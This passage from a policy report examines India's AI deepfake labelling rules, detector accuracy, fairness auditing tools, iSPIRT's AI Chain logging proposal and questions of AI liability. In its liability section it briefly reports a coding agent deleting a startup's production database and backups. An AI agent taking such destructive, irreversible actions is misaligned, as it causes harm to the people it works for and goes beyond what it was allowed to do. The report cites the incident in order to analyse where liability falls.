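MeitY also shortened the deadlines for dealing with unlawful content and complaints, whether or not AI was involved.

| What starts the clock | Earlier deadline | Deadline since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
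| Certain other complaints seeking removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The final version is narrower than the draft in some respects. The draft would have required a visual label "covering at least 10% of the surface area", or an audio disclosure during the first 10 per cent of a recording, as Outlook Business' *Govt Tightens Grip on Deepfakes, Drafts Rules for AI Transparency* (2025) reported. MeitY replaced these figures with a requirement that the label or disclosure be prominent. It also limited the rules to audio and visual material and added the exceptions for routine work.

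Other changes made the rules stricter. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), a critique by an international human rights organisation that works with video, points out that the draft did not include the duty to block unlawful material before publication or the provision allowing platforms to disclose a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim. The public therefore had no chance to comment on these two provisions, which are among the most intrusive. Six days after the rules took effect, the ministry corrected a drafting mistake. The notification had cited only India's code of criminal procedure in two places, and MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added the criminal code itself.

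In April 2026 the ministry proposed replacing "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" for the whole length of the content, and gave the public until 7 May to comment, ThePrint reported. A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. A continuous label would help people who start watching halfway through or receive a short extract, but it would not help with a video that the platform never identified as synthetic. DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels* reported that digital rights groups were concerned about the number of amendments under consideration at once.

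Another proposed rule would require intermediaries to obey MeitY's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action. This would let the ministry impose new technical requirements on platforms without amending the rules each time. In August an official said the ministry might bring that rule into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The government has continued to rely on advice for publishers. In November it asked streaming services and news sites to take greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

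### How well detectors work

Platforms can fulfil their duty to check users' declarations only if they can tell synthetic material from genuine material. Detectors often score well on laboratory datasets, where the fakes resemble those the detectors were trained on. Material from social media is harder to classify because the fakes come from many different generators, and people have often compressed the material, cropped it or added music to it.

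Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, tests detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. Leading open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well they separate fakes from genuine files. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on part of the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

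These figures show that a high laboratory score is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on ordinary uploads. They do not measure the accuracy of a platform's current system, because both generators and detectors have changed since 2024. WITNESS reached a similar conclusion from its TRIED benchmark and from a rapid response group that examines suspected deepfakes. It found that results varied by file type and context, with significant numbers of false positives and false negatives.

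A voice detector trained mainly on English may not work as well on Tamil or Bengali, or on speakers who switch between languages mid-sentence. IndicSynth, a 2025 dataset from researchers in Delhi, provides synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages, so developers can now test for this. A regulator would still need results for each language from the systems that platforms use.

Even an accurate detector can make many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a platform scans one million clips, of which 1 per cent are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the fake and the genuine clips. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine clips, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged clips are fake. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine clip in a hundred.

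The result depends heavily on the share of fakes. If 20 per cent of the clips were synthetic, about 83 per cent of the flags would be correct, but the platform would also flag 40,000 genuine clips. The same detector is more useful for sorting complaints, because users have already picked out suspicious material. If half of 10,000 reported clips were fake, it would flag 4,750 fakes and only 250 genuine clips. The Indian rule, however, requires large platforms to check declarations before publication, when the share of fakes is likely to be much lower.

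### The IndiaAI detection projects

The government is also funding Indian deepfake detectors. The IndiaAI Mission had approved 13 responsible AI projects by July 2026, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). Three deal directly with deepfakes. The total also includes work on other problems, such as bias and auditing, although IANS describes all 13 as deepfake detection projects.

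Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, is a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI programs divide the work of examining a file. AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic services directorate of Himachal Pradesh, is meant to improve the detection of forged audio and video, and also covers forged handwritten signatures. IIT Kharagpur is building a real-time detector for synthetic voices, which could be valuable against telephone fraud because a warning after the call comes too late.

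No accuracy or deployment figures appear to be public for any of the three detectors. MeitY could follow the committee's advice on prior testing by publishing each detector's error rates before police or platforms rely on it. The rates would be useful if they were measured on genuine and fake recordings that the developers had not used in training, and broken down by language and file type.

### Objections and the government's replies

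Few of the critics object to regulating deepfakes as such. WITNESS's *Submission on the Draft amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025) welcomed the government's intention. *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), from the American business chamber AMCHAM India, also called the intent sound but said several provisions raised operational and legal questions.

Free-speech groups worry most about over-removal. According to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026), a three-hour deadline leaves little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that remove parody, satire or political commentary. Cautious platforms will also remove doubtful posts because, according to Vikaspedia, they keep their immunity when they remove material to comply with the rules but can lose it by leaving unlawful material up.

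Officials argue that the old 36-hour limit was too slow once a post had gone viral. This is persuasive for intimate images, where every additional view harms the victim, and WITNESS accepts the need for speed in such cases. The argument is weaker for an allegedly defamatory political video, which is subject to the same three-hour deadline after a government notice. The notice must give reasons, but the person who posted the video has little time to contest them before the platform removes it.

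WITNESS also says the rules offer no notification or appeal when software makes a mistake. This is somewhat overstated for removals, since the 2021 rules already require large platforms to notify users and hear disputes when they remove certain content on their own initiative. But that requirement applies to removals, not to incorrect AI labels. A recording of a real assault could be publicly marked as synthetic, which would help the attacker deny it.

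On satire and ordinary creative work, the government points to its exceptions. "Not every AI-assisted creation or editing qualifies as SGI [synthetically generated information]," the ministry said in an FAQ reported by ThePrint. The exceptions protect someone who corrects the colours in a film or prepares training materials. They do not cover a realistic satirical video of a politician, although a clear label would make it less likely to deceive anyone. A deepfake detector also cannot determine whether an edit is in good faith or materially changes a video's meaning. The definition is too ambiguous to meet iSPIRT's condition for automating a policy.

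Companies have questioned whether the checks are feasible, and the cost could be hardest on smaller services. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reports an official's answer that large platforms already run this kind of detection. This shows that those platforms can install detectors, but not that the detectors are accurate enough to justify the legal duty. The answer is also of little help to a small video service. Such a service doesn't have to verify declarations, but if it offers tools for making or sharing synthetic material, it must still label that material, embed metadata and block unlawful content.

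The provenance rules name no common standard and do not require cryptographic signatures, so each company can invent its own metadata, and other platforms may be unable to read it or detect changes to it. Without a way to detect changes, the ban on removing metadata is difficult to enforce. The EU's AI Act requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as feasible, and a European Commission study (2026) assesses marking techniques against those criteria. WITNESS recommends California's approach, which requires companies to follow a widely accepted standard without prescribing a particular technology.

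The Indian identifier also records less than a C2PA history would, because it points to the service that processed a file but need not show what the AI did. A human rights group that uses AI to add subtitles to genuine footage could end up with a permanent platform identifier on its video and no record that only the subtitles were new. WITNESS fears that the government could make platforms link such identifiers to user accounts. Adopting C2PA would not by itself remove that danger. Its specifications allow people to redact some sensitive data, but companies' systems could override this protection, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

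The government presents the marks mainly as a service to viewers. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that the junior minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament in August 2026 that labels and traceable metadata help users identify synthetic material. They can do so when the AI service and the uploader cooperate. The fraudster in the earlier example does not cooperate, so the rules rely mainly on detectors against him. WITNESS would give more of the duty to AI developers, who can add marks when a file is created. Platforms would then have more reliable signals about material from mainstream services, and detectors would have fewer files to check, but the change would not affect people who run models that don't add marks.

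## Audit tools, activity logs and liability

Labels and detectors deal with an AI system's output. Checking whether a lender's model treats women worse than men requires testing the model itself, and if the model is biased, someone has to decide which company is responsible. Indian institutions are building tools for such tests. A government subcommittee and iSPIRT have also proposed keeping a technical record of who did what with each model to help establish responsibility.

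### Testing for bias

In October 2024, the IndiaAI Mission selected a group of responsible AI projects, including one at NIT Raipur on bias in healthcare systems. Another, from the research group CivicDataLab, is ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit meant to involve the people an algorithm affects. A third, at IIT Jodhpur, works on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked. The most convincing test is to compare the altered model with one trained without the data, but this requires the expensive retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

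Nishpaksh comes closest to a working compliance test. IIIT Delhi developed it with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecom department, to apply a voluntary fairness standard that TEC published in 2023. An assessor first rates the risk of bias by answering questions about the system and its uses. The assessor then chooses fairness measures, sets a threshold for each, runs the system on test data and compares the results across groups.

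Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and a model approves 600 of the men and 400 of the women. One common measure divides the lower approval rate by the higher, which gives 0.67. The model fails if the assessor sets the threshold at 0.8, a ratio that American regulators have long used in employment cases. But if those 600 men and 400 women are exactly the applicants who would repay, the model passes a different test, equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among those who would repay. To pass the first test, the lender could approve 80 women who would default or refuse 100 men who would repay.

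A failed test has no automatic consequence. The company can repair the model, use it anyway or avoid the test, and no regulator or court appears to have relied on a rating. Nishpaksh's developers demonstrated the tool on COMPAS, an American dataset about criminal defendants. This was a reasonable way to check the software, but it did not test how an Indian lender's model treats applicants of different castes. An assessor would need to know each applicant's caste to measure that, but lenders rarely record it, and guessing it from surnames is unreliable and intrusive.

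iSPIRT would add an automatic check to the clean rooms that DEPA uses for AI training. When a dataset arrives, software would compute its demographic make-up and compare it with "regulatory baselines". A regulator would have to set those baselines first. Even then, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can produce a biased model if it records the decisions of biased loan officers.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had an opportunity to make fairness testing compulsory in its sector, but news reports on its draft guidelines do not mention such a requirement. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reports that the draft, released on 30 October 2026 and open for comments until 27 November, applies the national Guidelines to telecom companies. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*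 reports that companies would need board-approved policies and would have to classify their AI systems by risk. They would also need approval before using a system and would have to report serious incidents, which EconoTimes describes as "critical- and high-severity".

TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, urged companies in September to test models before deployment and keep logs of their decisions. He also warned about fraud filters that wrongly flag legitimate customers, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). A fairness test could show whether such a filter makes more mistakes about some groups of customers than others.

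### The proposal for a liability chain

The January 2025 subcommittee wanted technology to help determine who was responsible for harm. It suggested using MeitY's consent artefact, the format behind DEPA's consent tokens, to give everyone in the AI ecosystem an immutable identity. Software could then track their activities and establish "liability chains", according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, a legal summary of the draft. The subcommittee expected this to encourage self-regulation and reduce the burden on ordinary enforcement. It also wanted automated tools to be reviewed periodically for accuracy, security, fairness and respect for rights such as privacy and free speech.

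Commentators found the proposal vague. The legal academic Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, could not tell whether "techno-legal" meant regulating the design of AI systems or only giving regulators better tools. Only the first would place duties on developers. The subcommittee had also envisaged tracing unlawful information through AI developers and deployers after a valid government request. Law students at NLIU Bhopal, in their *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), were concerned about this government access and asked for precise definitions of "unlawful information" and "security incidents", so that people could foresee when they might be liable.

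### How AI Chain would work

iSPIRT's proposed AI Chain is a more detailed design for such a record. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on the shopkeeper's loan. Each time the model runs, the system would issue a signed receipt. According to iSPIRT, the receipt would contain an identifier for the user, the versions of the model and dataset, the type of operation, the time and the operator responsible. The identifier would be scoped, meaning that each service sees a different one, much as Aadhaar gives different agencies different tokens. The receipt would leave out prompts, outputs and personal data. If a lawful investigation needed more, special credentials would release only the necessary details.

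The receipts would go into an append-only log, which lets operators add entries but exposes any attempt to change old ones. The log relies on a Merkle tree. This structure uses a hash function, H, which turns any record into a short code. In practice, nobody can find two different records with the same code. With four receipts, A, B, C and D, the tree works as follows:

1. The software hashes each receipt: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
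2. It hashes the results in pairs: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. It hashes those two results to get the root, r = H(p, q), which the operator signs and publishes.

To check that receipt C is in the log, an auditor needs only C, d, p and the published root. She hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q to get the root. If her result matches the published root, C was in the log when the operator published it. If someone had altered C, her result would not match.

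In a log of four entries, the proof for one receipt takes two extra hashes, d and p, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰) therefore needs 20. At the usual 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, so an auditor can check one receipt without downloading the rest of the log.

The technique is mature. iSPIRT points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Chrome and Apple have required such logging for certificates issued after 2018. Certificate issuers have a strong reason to log everything, because browsers can reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging. But when a bank runs a model on its own servers, nobody makes a similar check, so the bank could refuse the loan without producing a receipt.

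A Merkle proof cannot reveal events that nobody logged. Engineers could design an AI service to release an answer only after logging it, but a regulator would have to inspect the running software to confirm that it does. Someone outside the company must also keep copies of earlier roots, or the company could rebuild the tree around a false receipt and present the new root as the original.

### Causation and fault

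Even a complete log would leave much of a liability case unresolved. Suppose the shopkeeper claims that biased training data caused the bank to refuse her loan. The receipt shows which model and dataset the bank used. To test her claim, an expert would need to rerun the model with different details about her, or retrain it on different data. The receipt does not include her details, so the expert could not even rerun the model unless the bank had kept them elsewhere. If bias caused the refusal, a court would still have to decide whether the bank was careless to use that model.

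Liability can be unclear even when the facts are known. In April 2026, the founder of the startup PocketOS said that a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude had deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. A log could confirm the sequence of events but not show how to divide the blame among the startup, the maker of the coding tool and the developer of the model.

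ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) reports on an IIT Madras working paper that discusses this case. The working paper, whose co-authors include Sridhar and Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, argues that the Consumer Protection Act defines harm and deficient service broadly enough to cover AI. But the Act assumes that courts can distinguish each company's role, while in AI "responsibility is fragmented and overlapping". The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, gives the example of a doctor using a diagnostic app on their own data. The doctor is the supplier of the data, the person it describes and the end user. A unique identity would show who the doctor was, but not which of these roles mattered legally.

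TRAI's draft would make telecom companies directly answerable for failures in the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). The regulator could act against the company without first tracing the fault through its suppliers. Logs would still be useful if the company later wanted to recover its losses from a vendor.

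The law can also encourage companies to keep good records. In *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as one model. Under the directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A similar Indian rule would put a company at a legal disadvantage if a log were missing, which the cryptography behind AI Chain cannot do by itself.

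### The exchange between Matthan and iSPIRT

Rahul Matthan, a long-standing supporter of putting legal rules into software, objected to the liability chain on 15 January 2025, nine days after MeitY published the subcommittee's draft. In *The Governance Module*, he had proposed that digital marketplaces check that a taxi driver is licensed or a pharmacist is registered before allowing a sale. Software can handle such checks well because they have yes-or-no answers.

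He thought liability was different. In *The Report on AI Regulation* (2025), he warned that having "a techno-legal hammer" did not make every regulatory problem a nail. He wrote that the thought of using the consent artefact to identify and track people and companies "makes my skin crawl", because it went against the whole system's privacy-by-design approach. He also thought it would not work, because consent managers, such as the account aggregators, cannot establish immutable identities or see the content they carry.

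Matthan had raised a broader concern a year earlier. In *The Zone of Mischief*, he observed that people expect some latitude in how officials enforce the law. A police officer will probably forgive a driver who runs a red light on the way to hospital, but software that enforces the rule strictly would make no exception. Manufacturers could build cars that never exceed the speed limit, but regulators do not require them to. He called the gap between what the law permits and what a technology allows the "zone of mischief". He argued that this gap allows for emergencies and also lets innovators test whether old limits still make sense. He wanted designers of techno-legal systems to leave room for it.

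This argument applies most strongly to systems that block an action, such as the consent check in a data exchange. A log leaves the decision about punishment to people, but it could still shrink the zone of mischief, because officials who can see every minor breach may feel obliged to act on more of them.

iSPIRT's volunteers replied to Matthan by name on 3 September 2025. Their scoped identifiers and minimal receipts answer much of his privacy objection, but they do so by changing the design he had criticised. A different identifier for each service is close to the opposite of one immutable identity. To trace harm across several companies, someone would still need the power to link the identifiers. The volunteers acknowledge that people in power could misuse tracking data to create a surveillance state, and they rely on cryptography to detect and prevent unauthorised access. Cryptography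 would not stop a government that had given itself the legal authority to look.

Later that month, iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025) answered further objections. Some critics had said that technology changes too fast to be used as a regulatory tool. The paper replied that the law should set an outcome, such as preserving privacy in AI training, and let developers choose the method. It said regulators should measure progress towards that outcome, review the metrics regularly and audit the systems. It conceded that techno-legal approaches "may not be suited to directly assign liability" on their own. Auditors, regulators and courts would instead use AI Chain's records to reconstruct the events that led to a harm.

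Regulating by outcome is much easier to defend than the claim in the first post that AI Chain would ensure "accountability can't be avoided", but it is difficult to combine with automatic enforcement. A bank's software can reject an invalid consent token because "invalid" has an exact meaning, whereas "preserve privacy" has none until someone chooses a technique and, for differential privacy, a value of ε. If the law leaves those choices to developers, developers will partly decide how much privacy the law requires, and regulators will need auditors to check what they chose.

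Matthan and Sharad Sharma both sat on the committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, but the document's techno-legal passage omits the liability chain. The *Guidelines* instead recommend graded liability, in which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. They also call for audit trails, especially in critical sectors, which could help a company show that it had tested a model or responded to warnings.

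The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report problems confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The government would need to keep this database separate from any duty to preserve evidence, such as logs, for court, because companies will report less if they expect their voluntary reports to be used in lawsuits.

### Can law be written as code?

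The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can regulate behaviour much as law does, by determining what people can do. His argument does not imply that software can replace every kind of law. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but leave others in doubt. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates.

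Even a numerical rule can require interpretation. Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using data from a car's hour-long commute. All the programmers had the same speeds and limits, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading. They had to decide, for example, whether a brief excess counted and when one offence ended and another began. A specification reviewed by lawyers reduced the differences in one group but did not eliminate them. Even for speed limits, then, iSPIRT's condition that a rule be "unambiguous and computable" is harder to meet than it seems.

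Fairness is far more open-ended. In the earlier loan example, the model failed one fairness test and passed another. Software can run both tests, but it cannot determine which one Indian law requires. India's constitution permits quotas for disadvantaged groups, so identical treatment is not always the legal goal. Once a legislature, regulator or court has chosen a measure and a threshold for lending, a program can apply them consistently, but the same choice may not suit hiring or medical diagnosis.

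People also need a way to contest the result. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt has argued that written law leaves room to dispute what a rule means, whereas code can apply one interpretation before anyone can object. For a blocked payment, a quick appeal to a person may be enough, but someone who stands to lose food rations or medical treatment needs the benefit to continue during the appeal. In either case, the person needs to know which rule the software applied and what information it used. AI Chain's receipts would identify the model but not the reasons for its decision.

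Programmers can also get the law wrong. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, in effect changing the law without a vote or public consultation. A government that publishes a draft rule for comment could also publish its software specification, with test cases showing how the program handles difficult facts. Lawyers could then check the legal interpretation and engineers the code.

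### Judges and auditors

iSPIRT is right that India is short of judges. The India Justice Report of 2025 counted about 15 judges per million people, whereas the Law Commission had recommended 50 in 1987. The IIT Madras paper adds that enforcement agencies lack technical capacity, which it gives as one reason why no consumer case about AI had reached an Indian court. Auditing is less scarce than iSPIRT suggests, at least in some industries. In a 2024 survey by the Centre for Internet & Society, 77 per cent of healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of technology companies said they conducted audits or evaluations of their data privacy and security measures. These answers do not show how good the audits were.

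Logs could help a few auditors cover a great deal of activity. If 1 per cent of the entries in a large log break a rule, an auditor who checks about 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The sample needed is almost the same for a log of a million entries as for one of a billion. This is perhaps the best argument for AI Chain, but it holds only if the log is complete and the auditor can recognise a violation from the receipt. A receipt could show that an unapproved model was used, for instance, but not that a refusal was unfair.

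Automation can also create work for judges and officials. The southern Indian state of Telangana used software that combined government databases to flag people as ineligible for subsidised food, and it cancelled many ration cards. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. Each review required an official to examine a household's circumstances. By July that year, officials had processed 205,734 applications for review and found 15,471 of the applicants eligible, or about 7.5 per cent, Al Jazeera reported in 2024.

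The Centre for Internet & Society wants the government to assess and strengthen existing institutions before it adopts techno-legal measures. It cites a blockchain system for land records in Andhra Pradesh, which had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. Waiting for fully staffed courts would leave many people unprotected for years, so iSPIRT has a good case for automating simple checks now. The savings from those checks could pay for staff to handle appeals. The IIT Madras paper also suggests that the AI Safety Institute help consumer forums build the technical skills they lack.
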